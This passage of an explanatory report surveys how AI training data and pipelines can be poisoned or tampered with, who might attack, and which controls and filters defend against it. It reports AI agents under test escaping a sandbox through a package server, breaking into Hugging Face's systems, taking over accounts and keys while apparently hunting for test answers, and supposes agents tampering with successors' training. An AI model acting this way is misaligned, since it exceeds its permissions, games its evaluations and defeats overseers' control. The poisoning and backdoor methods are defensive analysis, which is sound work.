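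The study covered ads that outside networks place automatically, but not sponsored articles, which publishers approve and post themselves. A crawler would probably collect these articles, but an attacker would have to persuade publishers one at a time.

### Lists of links

When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an outsider can change its contents without changing the list. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain expire, anyone can buy the domain and put new content at the old addresses for later users of the dataset to download.

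An attacker can get into the pipeline by buying expired domains that once hosted images listed in a training dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) calculated that $60 spent on such domains in 2022 would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The buyer could have chosen what appeared at the listed addresses, but could not have changed the addresses themselves or any copies that people had already downloaded.

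The researchers notified the owners and recommended publishing a hash of each file alongside its address, so that downloaders could check the file against it. Several owners, including LAION, did so. The check also rejects some harmless images, because a hash changes even when a website only resizes or recompresses a picture.

The same work described an attack on Wikipedia. Many developers get Wikipedia's text from copies made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the next copy. The edit can end up in the dataset even if volunteers remove it from the live page minutes later. An attacker who posts comments and waits for a crawler can't control the timing this way.

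### Bought data, user feedback and synthetic data

Because most post-training data is private, an attacker usually needs an insider at the developer or its supplier. Banerjee and Aarne expect such attacks to succeed more often than attacks through the web, because an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They also suspect that developers check this data less carefully. Companies know that strangers try to poison the web, but may trust data they have paid for.

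A worker at a supplier probably sees less of the developer's filters than an employee would, but can still write complete requests and answers. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, a few dozen poisoned examples were often enough for an attack to succeed. One person could write that many in a few days, and the examples would not look unusual in a large delivery.

When a developer trains a model on its users' ratings, almost anyone can try to poison the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could coax a model into biased or harmful answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up, which might shift the model's behaviour over time. They don't cite a case where this has worked. Attackers can only reward what the model already produces, and many honest users rate the same model, so this attack seems better suited to strengthening a slight bias than to planting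 a backdoor with a precise trigger.

Developers also train on text that other models wrote. Anyone who controls one of those models, or who publishes a poisoned model that developers use to generate training text, can influence the new model without accessing the developer's systems. *Homeopathic Learning* showed a student model picking up a trait from lists its teacher model wrote.

A language model can also rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison planted in pages that had already passed the filters. After rewriting, 65.3% of the documents still contained the claim that one company was better than its rival. In documents with a trigger and a harmful answer, the answer survived 70% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%. Random characters almost always disappeared. Rewriting thus works better against backdoors with odd-looking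 triggers than against propaganda. The test used an uncompromised rewriting model. An attacker who compromised that model could alter every document it processed.

### Software, hubs and people with access

Training programs depend on many software packages that outsiders maintain. If an attacker takes over one of them and the developer installs the new version, the attacker's code runs with the training program's permissions. It could change data as the program reads it, alter the weights or copy passwords for other machines. An attacker with this access no longer has to get poisoned examples past filters or plant enough of them to create a backdoor.

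The servers that deliver software packages can also be weak points. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw in one of these servers, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that compares the companies' public statements. OpenAI had let the agents reach the server so they could install software, and the flaw gave them a path to the open internet.

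Hubs are websites where developers publish models and datasets for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face. Anyone with an account can upload a poisoned model, but the attacker then has to wait for someone to choose it. Changing a popular model would do more harm, but the attacker would need access to the owner's account or the hub's own systems.

An attacker can also get in through malicious code in model files. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*, a Russian news item from 2024, reports that researchers found such code in about 100 models on Hugging Face. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations, but the researchers judged ten to be truly malicious, and one opened a remote connection to the user's machine. If the code runs on a developer's workstation, the attacker may get into the training pipeline from there.

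An employee with the right permissions, such as a researcher, could add examples to a dataset or edit the weights directly without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits easy to notice. Setting weights to zero leaves obvious gaps, and adding random noise causes the model to make many more errors than the copies saved during training. They worry more about an attacker who separately trains a poisoned version and replaces the real model with it. The poisoned version would perform normally, so the developer would have to detect the swap by comparing its hash or signature with that of the genuine model.

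AI agents that write code at companies that build models may have similar permissions. A misbehaving agent, or an outsider who takes control of one, could alter data or scripts.

### Who would try it

Banerjee and Aarne assess the likely attackers by judgement, without data on how often anyone attempts an attack. They put states first. A state has money, trained staff and knowledge of unpublished software flaws, and may want to weaken a rival's military or intelligence systems. It also has reasons to hold back, because it faces diplomatic consequences and perhaps retaliation if the target identifies it, and each secret flaw it uses may become useless once someone notices.

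Their report opens with a fictional attack in 2028 that combines several routes. Chinese operatives phish engineers at an American AI company, use the stolen access to learn how its data filters work, and then fill public code repositories with text designed to pass those filters. The main problem with poisoning the web is not knowing what will get through, and the story shows how a little inside knowledge could solve it.

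Banerjee and Aarne call insiders moderately likely attackers. An insider could act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign service recruited them. Fear of prosecution may deter some insiders, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests how American computer-crime law applies to an employee who uses authorised access to corrupt a model. Junior researchers often work directly with the data and weights, and attract less attention than senior staff.

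Executives can overrule security staff, give business reasons for unusual access and influence any inquiry that follows. A chief executive who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty might order employees to build one. The report cites Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as cases where leaders deceived the public when nobody held them to account. None of these cases involved AI, so they show that executives sometimes abuse their power, but not how likely one is to order a model with a hidden loyalty.

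An AI agent whose goals differ from its developer's might also tamper with the training of the next model to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably could not do this or maintain a lasting hidden loyalty. The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later weakens part of that judgement, because the agents involved got into another company's production systems without a person approving each step. The break-in is not evidence that any agent has tried to shape its successor.

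Terrorist groups have less money and skill than states, and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne consider them moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed.

They think ordinary criminals are less likely to poison models because ransomware and theft pay better and need less specialised knowledge. They do consider that a criminal could profit by biasing a model that investors use in favour of certain shares and buying those shares in advance. But the criminal couldn't be sure that the advice would move the price, would have to time the purchases to the model's release, and might attract a regulator's attention.

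This reasoning is more convincing for biased answers than for agents that run commands. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Ransomware groups need this kind of access to victims' computers. If such backdoors become reliable and cheap to plant, criminals will have a much clearer motive.

### Sabotage, a jailbreak and propaganda

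The best-known cases involve an intern, a security researcher, a propaganda network and AI agents under test. These cases are weak evidence of how often states try to get into the pipeline, since a successful secret operation would not be public.

The clearest case of insider interference comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of a model. It described the target as a research project, said its commercial products were unaffected, and called online accounts of the losses exaggerated. It later sued the intern for damages. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the harm but little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, so its statement is fairly good evidence that one person with ordinary access could disrupt training. The company reported sabotage and did not mention a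 backdoor or a poisoned model reaching the public.

The poisoning of DeepSeek R1 is much less certain. Banerjee and Aarne report it as fact, based on a write-up that the attacker, Pliny the Liberator, co-wrote. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the data included Pliny's text from public code repositories.

Even if the phrases did unlock R1, poisoning may not be the reason. People regularly find prompts that get past a model's restrictions without having poisoned anything. A chatbot with web search might also have found the planted text while answering, which would be prompt injection. The best test would be to train the same model without those repositories and try the phrases again, which only DeepSeek could do. The poisoning claim is plausible, but nobody has publicly proved it.

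The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov adds that researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites.

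A citation shows that the chatbot's answer drew on the network, but not that the network changed the model. Chatbots often search the web before answering and link to what they find, so a model that never trained on a Pravda page could still cite one. Researchers could better judge whether the network changed the model by asking the same questions with search turned off and comparing models trained before and after the network grew. Until someone does so, the evidence supports only an effect on answers. The distinction matters because a chatbot's operator can block a website from search results in minutes but can't easily remove its influence from trained weights.

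Evidence about software packages is also incomplete. Outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to activity affecting RubyGems, a public repository of packages for the Ruby programming language, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Many companies install software from RubyGems, but the reported link doesn't establish that the agents changed a package or that an altered package reached a machine used to train a model.

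### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest public source of models and datasets. The company found no evidence that the agents altered any public model or dataset, but that finding depends on how much of the intrusion its investigators could see.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. One was in a program that runs code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in how the site read a dataset's configuration. The agents used these weaknesses to run their own code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The dataset harmed the company that processed it without anyone training a model on it.

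OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its models had exploited Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, for hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards turned off. It concluded that they were looking for answers to the test. That would explain why the five customer datasets Hugging Face identified had names and files that seemed related to benchmark problems and solutions.

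The campaign ran from July 9 to 13, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for the last two and a half days. Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but enough succeeded for the agents to keep going. They reached an internal database and a few code repositories. The company's controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one object that held 136 keys.

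*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the reconstruction that Hugging Face published on July 27. The agents had obtained write permissions, but investigators found no unauthorised changes to Hugging Face's code and no alterations to its shipped software packages or system images. They also found no sign that the agents had written to a database from the examined machines.

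Together, these findings make it unlikely that the agents corrupted a hosted model. Their apparent motive also makes it unlikely, since an agent looking for test answers gains nothing by changing someone else's weights. But the agents could have made changes that left no record in the logs, or worked from a machine that nobody examined. Hugging Face's statement about models and datasets covered only public content. The company made it on July 16, three days after cutting off the agents, while it was still assessing whether they had reached partner or customer data. The public accounts don't establish whether the write permissions would have let the agents change hosted models.

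OpenAI's agents had been active on the site two months earlier. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that they took over two accounts and used them from May 13 to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, The Straits Times reported. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought it looked like a search for weaknesses, but found no evidence that it led to a break-in. A stolen account can still be enough to attack the supply of models, because if it has upload permission, whoever holds it can replace the owner's published files without breaking into the hub.

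Owners who kept hashes of their files from before May can check them against the files now on the site. A match would rule out a lasting change but not a swap that the attacker later reversed, so anyone who downloaded a model in between would have to check their own copy.

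## How can access to training data and training runs be controlled?

A developer can limit who changes the data, code and model weights on its own machines, though it can't stop strangers from posting on the web. Most of the methods come from software security, where companies have long guarded against employees or intruders inserting malicious code. They are harder to apply to training data, because a dataset is far larger than a codebase and a reviewer can't tell from reading it what a model will learn.

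### Who may change what

Least-privilege access means that each person and program gets only the permissions their work requires. An analyst who studies a dataset can read it but not edit it, so an attacker who steals the analyst's password can't use it to poison the data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, recommends dividing a developer's systems into areas with separate permissions. Data from outside arrives in one area, and engineers process it in another and train models in a third. An intruder on an application developer's laptop then has no direct path to the training data. The drawbacks are mostly administrative, since somebody has to grant and review permissions, and researchers who change projects have to wait for new ones.

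Permissions must also cover the underlying storage. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, points out in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) that an attacker who can write directly to storage bypasses the checks in the software that normally edits the data.

Least privilege can't stop people who need write access for their jobs from misusing it. Multi-party authorisation helps protect against this because a change takes effect only after two or more people approve it. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, describe how Google, their employer, applies this rule to software. As a company grows, so does the chance that an employee is malicious or that an outsider has taken over someone's workstation. Google's data centres therefore run a program only if several people have reviewed its code and an approved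 system has built it. The settings used to run the program have similar protection.

Requiring a second person to review each change protects data less well than code. A second engineer can read 40 changed lines of code, but not 100,000 new training examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing a dataset with high confidence after every change may be too expensive or impossible. In practice, the second person mostly confirms that the change has a known source and a sensible purpose. This check would stop an employee from quietly adding a file, but not someone who hides poisoned examples in an expected delivery of data.

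Two people can also collude, or a senior one can order the other to approve. An approver outside the requester's chain of command would make such an order harder to give and to hide, but the decision would be slower and the approver would know less about the work.

### Storage that keeps every version

Write-once storage accepts new files but does not let anyone alter or delete old ones. Anyone who wants to change a label has to save a new version, and the original remains available for comparison. This stops silent edits to data that the developer has already checked.

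*AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a similar arrangement. Each lasting change to a data item, even cropping a picture, becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. The sheet also notes that an organisation may need to delete old material, which this kind of storage is built to prevent. The arrangement also takes up more space, because the developer keeps every version of a very large dataset.

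An attacker who can't edit the approved version of the data might still point the training program at a different version. The file that specifies which versions each run uses therefore needs the same protection as the data.

Periodic re-hashing recomputes the hashes of stored files and compares them with the originals, which reveals changes that other controls failed to prevent. A mismatch may come from an attacker or a failing disk. The original hashes must be stored where people who edit the data can't change them, because an attacker who can change both a file and its hash leaves no mismatch. Re-hashing also misses a change made and reversed between two checks, unless the training program repeats the check when it loads the data. Each full check of a web-scale dataset requires rereading all of it.

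Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies of the training data in different locations, each with its own integrity checks. Extra copies increase storage costs, but they let the developer restore data that an attacker or an accident has damaged. Copies that update automatically from the main dataset will soon contain the same poisoned data, so a useful backup needs different administrators or a delay before it updates.

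A transformation log records what people and programs did to the data between collection and training. Software may deduplicate, translate, reformat, label and filter documents during this period, and an attacker could interfere at any of those steps. If investigators later find poison, they can use a good log to trace which step introduced it and which models were trained on the result. The log doesn't block tampering by itself, but it may deter insiders who know it will contain their names.

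For synthetic data, Banerjee and Aarne want the log to record which model wrote each sample. They report that a teacher model passes hidden traits to a student model only when both derive from the same base model, and conclude that developers should be most suspicious of text written by the model they are training.

Keeping a complete log is difficult. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare several methods. Developers can build logging into the software libraries that read and write datasets, but the log will omit any program that doesn't use those libraries. They can collect the storage system's records of every file access. These are complete but hard to match to particular datasets and models. Or they can run each job in a sandbox, a closed environment that allows only the inputs and outputs on an approved list and records each one.

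### Closing off the training run

A sandbox prevents attacks as well as recording activity. A malicious script can't fetch a dataset that isn't on the approved list, and a compromised software package can't send stolen passwords to an outside server. OWASP's guide calls for the strictest controls in the training environment because they can protect a run even when an attacker controls a less secure part of the company.

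Training is hard to sandbox because it is less orderly than building ordinary software. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it is often a series of improvised steps that no central file records, spread over several systems and run on special hardware that is hard to isolate. Many training libraries also let engineers add data or code during a run, because restarting would be so expensive, and an attacker could use the same feature. A sandbox works only if the company requires everyone to use it, which means giving up some of these shortcuts.

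Even a closed environment needs software from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment through the server that supplied their packages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends locking every package to an exact version, checking its hash and scanning it for known flaws before it reaches the training machines. That would stop an altered package from arriving as a routine update. It wouldn't reveal malicious code already in the approved version, and engineers who lock versions have to install security updates deliberately.

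An attacker may also leave the documents unchanged and alter how often the model trains on them. Developers assign each source a share of the training mix, called a mixture weight. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Raising the forum share to 20% would train the model on four times as much forum text, including any poison in it, and every hash of the data would still match. The coalition therefore wants developers to record the mixture weights cryptographically too.

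Long training runs save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which the run can resume after a failure. The coalition describes how an insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force a restart, so that training continues from the altered weights. The program would detect the change if it hashed each checkpoint when saving it and checked the hash when loading it. But this detects only changes made while the checkpoint is in storage. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

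### Suppliers and staff

When a developer buys data, someone else has already had a chance to change it. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to check a dataset as far as possible before storing it and to sign it when it arrives. They also suggest requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised material.

A supplier could sign that statement honestly even if one of its workers had planted examples that nobody noticed. The certificate gives the buyer someone to hold responsible and may weed out careless suppliers, but it offers little assurance against a skilled attack. A record of which worker wrote each example would be more useful, because the buyer could see when one person had contributed an unusual share and remove that person's work if suspicion arose later. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on such records, which would trace the data through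 everyone who handled it. Close vetting raises the price of data and may exclude small suppliers, and tracking workers intrudes on their privacy.

Insider-threat programmes apply similar scrutiny to a developer's own employees. OWASP recommends screening people who work on development and watching for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. A programme might also withdraw permissions promptly when staff leave and give employees a confidential way to report concerns about colleagues. Junior staff belong in the programme too, because an intern at ByteDance disrupted a training project.

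Such a programme would raise many false alarms at a company where researchers routinely start jobs at midnight. Heavy monitoring can also make employees less open about mistakes, including ones that affect security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend stronger programmes anyway, but they doubt that most companies have the expertise to resist a foreign intelligence service that recruits or places an employee. They want governments, which have decades of experience with this problem, to help.

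### What an AI agent may change

A coding agent that runs under an engineer's account can usually do whatever the engineer can. A backdoor or a successful prompt injection would give those permissions to an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne add that if AI companies automate their own research as planned, an agent with its own goals would have many chances to tamper with its successor's training.

They recommend assuming that the agent may be compromised and limiting what it can do. It should have narrow tasks, work in an isolated environment and leave a record for people to review, with closer attention to sensitive operations. In a training pipeline, this could mean giving each agent its own account. The agent could propose a change to a data-processing script and test it on a sample, but it couldn't write to the approved dataset, start the training run for a release, edit the logs or extend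 its own permissions.

Agents complicate multi-party authorisation. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, both may have the same backdoor, so the second approval adds little. Banerjee and Aarne propose research on systems in which independent models must agree before a high-stakes action. Two models from different developers would be less likely to share a fault, though both could have trained on the same poisoned web pages. Human approval avoids shared faults, but an agent can produce changes faster than people can read them, and a tired reviewer may approve anything that passes the automated tests.

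The limits should also cover the files that shape behaviour in post-training. OWASP lists human feedback data, reward functions (the programs that score a model's answers in reinforcement learning), system prompts and agent configurations. An agent that changed a reward function could teach the next model a behaviour without adding any training examples. OWASP recommends having different people write, review and deploy changes.

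### Why the filters need protection

Many of the filters that clean training data are themselves trained models. Knowing how these filters work helps an attacker write poisoned data that gets past them, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the details confidential.

They also describe two ways to attack the filters directly. An attacker could replace a good filter with a less accurate one, or could tamper with a filter during its development, for example by poisoning its training examples. The second attack is harder to notice because the developer approves and hashes the damaged filter as the official version, so it passes later integrity checks.

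Multi-party authorisation and a protected log of every update make it harder to replace the filter unnoticed. Canary tests can reveal both attacks. The developer plants examples it knows to be malicious and checks that the filter removes them. If they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. The developer has to keep the canaries secret and change them regularly, because an attacker who knew them could build a filter that catches them and misses everything else. The developer also has to make sure that any canary the filter misses never reaches a training run.

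A developer can divide the work among teams so that no one insider learns the whole system. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, one team detects spam while another looks for messages hidden in ordinary text. An employee who sells secrets then reveals only part of the defence. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that people who can't discuss their work with each other are less productive and may build worse filters. The division also concentrates power in the few who know the whole system.

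Dividing knowledge also makes multi-party authorisation harder, because the second person has to understand a change to judge it. If only two people know how a filter works, an attacker needs to deceive or recruit only those two, and the work stops when either is away. Open projects share this knowledge instead. The filters for the Dolma 3 dataset are public, so attackers can study them, but outside researchers can also test them and report faults, as Graf and colleagues did.

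### One change to a fine-tuning dataset

Suppose an engineer wants to add 10,000 coding questions and answers from an outside supplier to a model's fine-tuning data. A worker at the supplier has poisoned 50 of them. That number is within the range that usually worked when Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The engineer files a request that names the supplier, the purpose and the expected size. Least-privilege access prevents her from adding the data herself, so an attacker with her password could submit a false request but couldn't carry it out. The delivery arrives in the area reserved for outside data, where software checks the supplier's signature and computes a hash. These checks would detect a file that an attacker swapped on its way from the supplier, but not the worker's poisoned examples, which were already in the file when the supplier signed it.

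The filters run next. The log records their versions and what they removed, and a few canaries show whether they are working. Then a second engineer reviews the delivery by reading 200 random examples. The chance that the sample contains none of the 50 poisoned examples is about 0.98^50, or 36%. Even if the reviewer sees one, it may look like a reasonable answer to a coding question.

After a reviewer approves the data, the storage system saves it as a new version of the dataset and keeps the old one. Any later change to the file will cause a mismatch at the next hash check. The training settings, which include the hash of the chosen version and its share of the training mix, need separate approval. The training program runs in a sandbox, won't start if the hash is wrong, and can't load data that the settings don't list. Each time it resumes from a checkpoint, it also verifies the checkpoint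 file.

If nothing else finds the 50 examples, the model trains on them. The controls have protected the delivery from the engineer's stolen password, later editing and substitution, but they have also preserved the worker's poison. They can still help if a user later discovers the backdoor. The developer can use the log to trace the model to its dataset version and then to the delivery, find every other model that used that delivery, and retrain from the dataset version before it.

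### Which controls catch which attack

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) compared controls against two attacks on a small model that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset held about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. The model's inputs were spectrograms, which are images of the strength of each pitch over time.

In one attack, Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. The resulting model mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars on average over three training runs. In the other attack, he also stamped a small white square on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks, as a trigger. Overall accuracy was 87.6% for the clean model, 87.6% after the relabelling alone and 87.4% after the attack with the square.

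Overall accuracy did not reveal the damage because trucks are rare. If a model misclassifies every test example of a class that makes up a fraction β of the test set, and the other classes are unaffected, overall accuracy falls by at most β. For trucks, that limit is 2.7 percentage points, which Dahme considers smaller than the normal variation between training runs. Accuracy was an especially poor measure in this experiment because a model that always predicted "car" would have scored about 84%.

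The table gives his ratings of each control.

| Control | Catches relabelling | Catches relabelling with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No |
| Results for each class | Yes | No |
| Hashes of label files | Yes | Partly |
| Hashes of spectrogram files | Yes | Yes |
| Signed files at every stage | Yes | Yes |
| Search for unusual features in the data | Partly | Yes |
| Visual inspection of spectrograms | Partly | Yes |

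Dahme writes that no single control catches both attacks, but his table lists two controls as catching both. The rating for hashing the spectrogram files is doubtful, because the first attack changed only labels and the hashes would still have matched. Signing every stage is the only control in the table that seems likely to catch both.

The ratings in the second column also fit a backdoor that activates only on its trigger better than they fit the attack in the experiment. The model misclassified 94.87% of test trucks with the white square and the same share without it. The 48 relabelled recordings made up about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, and the model seems to have learned to classify trucks as cars with or without the trigger. Checking the results for each class would therefore have exposed this attack, although the table rates that control "No". The same check would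 miss a backdoor that stayed inactive on ordinary trucks.

Dahme's proposed defence uses a Merkle tree, which summarises a whole dataset in one hash. The program hashes each recording together with its label, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes those, repeating this until one hash is left. Changing any label changes the final hash, and the training program then does not start. Checking a single recording against the final hash requires only about log₂ *N* other hashes, where *N* is the number of recordings, or 14 for a dataset of this size.

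Dahme built this check, but the ratings in the table are judgements, and he reports no detection rates to support them. He lists 192 relabelled trucks at his highest setting, although elsewhere he counts only about 182 trucks in the training set. An annotation company that mislabelled trucks before signing its work would also pass every cryptographic check in the table. The experiment is a good reason to examine results for rare classes separately, but it is weak evidence of how these controls would perform on a large language model.

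### What official and industry guidance asks for

NSA and its partners give the most concrete official advice on protecting data from tampering. They ask organisations to keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, so that nobody can alter it undetected. The original data should carry a digital signature, and each person who revises it should sign the revision. This applies to fine-tuning and human feedback data as well as the main training set. They also say that the organisation that acquires the data is responsible for protecting it from insiders as soon as it arrives. But the advice is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

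The Coalition for Secure AI asks for two-person review of the code that defines a model and warns against systems that let engineers bring unreviewed changes from their own computers into a production training run. It also calls for protecting the tests, because someone who can falsify a model's test results could get a corrupted version approved for release. The coalition says earlier industry frameworks concentrate on attacks against finished models and neglect risks during development.

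By Google's own account, its controls on code were much more advanced than its controls on data in April 2024. The company had spent about a decade building protections for its software. It was still introducing signed records that tie each model to the account that trained it, so that an insider couldn't overwrite the weights unnoticed. For datasets, Google recorded an identifier, an owner, a location and a hash, but Chaudhuri and colleagues state that these records did not yet establish that nobody had tampered with the data. The company was still deciding whether to record only a dataset's address or to encode every example separately. It may have settled these questions since then.

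NIST is working on more detailed rules. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays for five uses of AI, including one for AI developers. (The project's name referred to "AI systems" until October 2026, when a presidential order made federal agencies adopt the new term.) NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline for discussion, which covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models. On October 20, 2026, the project's page still offered only that outline and a 2025 concept paper, so AI developers had no overlay to follow.

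Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST grade its standards by the attackers they are meant to stop. The first level would protect against insiders and criminal groups with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, the second against state-backed operations with around 100 people and $10 million, and the third against a leading power's top-priority operations, with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. They think known methods can achieve only the first level and that the other two need more research. Adopting every control described here might therefore stop a disgruntled employee but still leave a developer vulnerable to a determined state.

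They also want the government to pay for tests. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist companies would start with some level of access and try to corrupt a model. The companies would attack a replica of the pipeline, since damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars. In the first rounds they would have full access and know the defences, and later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time until the defenders could reliably stop the attacks. Unlike written guidance, the results would show which controls matter most.

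### The cost to research

The main objection to these controls is that they slow research. Training a model involves many small experiments, and a researcher who needs a colleague's approval for every change to a dataset will run fewer of them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their own recommendations greatly reduce productivity and say that this keeps companies from adopting them, though they don't estimate how much time would be lost.

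Experience with optional security supports the objection. Hugging Face lets developers sign the models they upload, but few do. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect this is because managing the keys takes effort and signing slows the upload. Google's model-signing software could sign every checkpoint, but Google left this off by default because the files are huge and signing them could delay training.

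One reply is to make the secure method automatic. Google's build service signs software without any work from engineers. The company introduced its rules in stages over several years, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that thousands of teams now comply with minimal overhead. This is Google's assessment of its own system, and it covers ordinary software, which is easier to standardise than training.

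A developer can also reserve the strictest controls for models it intends to release. Researchers could then experiment freely on small models and would need approval only to move data or code into a production run. This removes most of the daily inconvenience, but it works only if nobody bypasses the approval step, for example by copying a dataset from an experiment to meet a deadline.

Some controls may also save time. Good records let engineers trace a fault in a finished model to its cause, and software can reject an unsuitable dataset before an expensive run begins. A developer that discovered poisoned data after pretraining might have to start again, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be financially catastrophic. But a company that expects no attack will consider only the delay the controls cause, especially if its competitors accept the risk. Banerjee and Aarne therefore doubt that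 market pressure alone will lead developers to pay for these protections.

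## Can filters remove poisoned data before training?

Filters can remove crude poison, and in some experiments on fine-tuning data they removed all of it. Nobody has shown that a filter can reliably find a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale pretraining corpus. Access controls don't solve this problem because they protect all the data the developer has approved, including any poison in it.

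*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act. Before training, a developer can look for suspicious examples and delete them. During training, the developer can favour examples that seem reliable or limit the effect of the others. After training, the developer can test the finished model. Acting early is attractive because repeating a large training run is expensive.

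### Sources, quality and repeated text

The simplest filters screen text by its source. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight in the training mix. If a developer halved that weight, an attacker would need to plant about twice as much text to get the same amount of poison into training. But trusted sources can also carry poison, as the well-timed Wikipedia edit showed, and a model trained only on vetted publishers would miss much of what people write online.

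Developers built quality filters to remove spam and badly written pages, so these filters tend to miss poison that looks like neither, such as a short comment on a well-written page.

Deduplication removes repeated text, so it would reduce a passage that an attacker had posted a thousand times to one copy. But a filter for exact matches misses reworded copies, and a looser one begins to delete legitimate text, such as standard licences and news reports of the same event. Li and colleagues mention deduplication only as a way to improve data quality so that models make fewer false statements, and don't list it among the defences against poisoning.

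### Examples that stand out

Outlier detection looks for examples that affect a model differently from the rest. Some methods feed each example to a model, record its internal activity and sort the examples into clusters, on the assumption that poisoned examples will form their own cluster. These methods need enough poisoned examples to form a cluster, and they can also split a clean dataset into two clusters.

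Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning example separately. They calculate its gradient, which describes how training on that example alone would change the weights in the model's last layer. The gradient is a large table of numbers, and a standard method called singular value decomposition breaks it into separate directions of change, each with a strength σ. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 strongest directions and convert their strengths into shares that add up to one, *p*ⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ. The score is the entropy of those shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

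*H* = −(1 / log 16) × Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

A score near 0 means that one direction dominates, and a score of 1 means that all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues think this is because an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one trains the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. The program plots how many examples have each score and removes those scoring above the dip between the two peaks. If it finds no clear dip, it uses a fixed limit of 0.7.

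The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, using four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of backdoor. One example in ten was poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and models trained on the remaining data never showed the planted behaviour. It also caught every poisoned example when the poisoned share was as low as 1%.

The false alarm rate varied much more. When the data contained no poison, the filter discarded 0.06% of the examples in two datasets, 0.58% in another and 10.6% in WebQA, a set of short factual questions. Two clustering methods did worse on average, and one discarded almost half of the clean WebQA examples.

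These results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but the test was easier than a real attack might be. The poisoned share never fell below 1%, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000. All four attacks also added the same conspicuous text to the end of an answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues believe this text made the gradients so distinctive. A coding example with a subtle security flaw might not stand out in the same way.

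Zhao and colleagues also tried attacks by someone who knew how the filter worked and padded the poisoned examples with ordinary content. The filter still caught all of them. But they acknowledge that a stronger attacker could design examples specifically to lower the score, which they did not test.

### Classifiers and language models as judges

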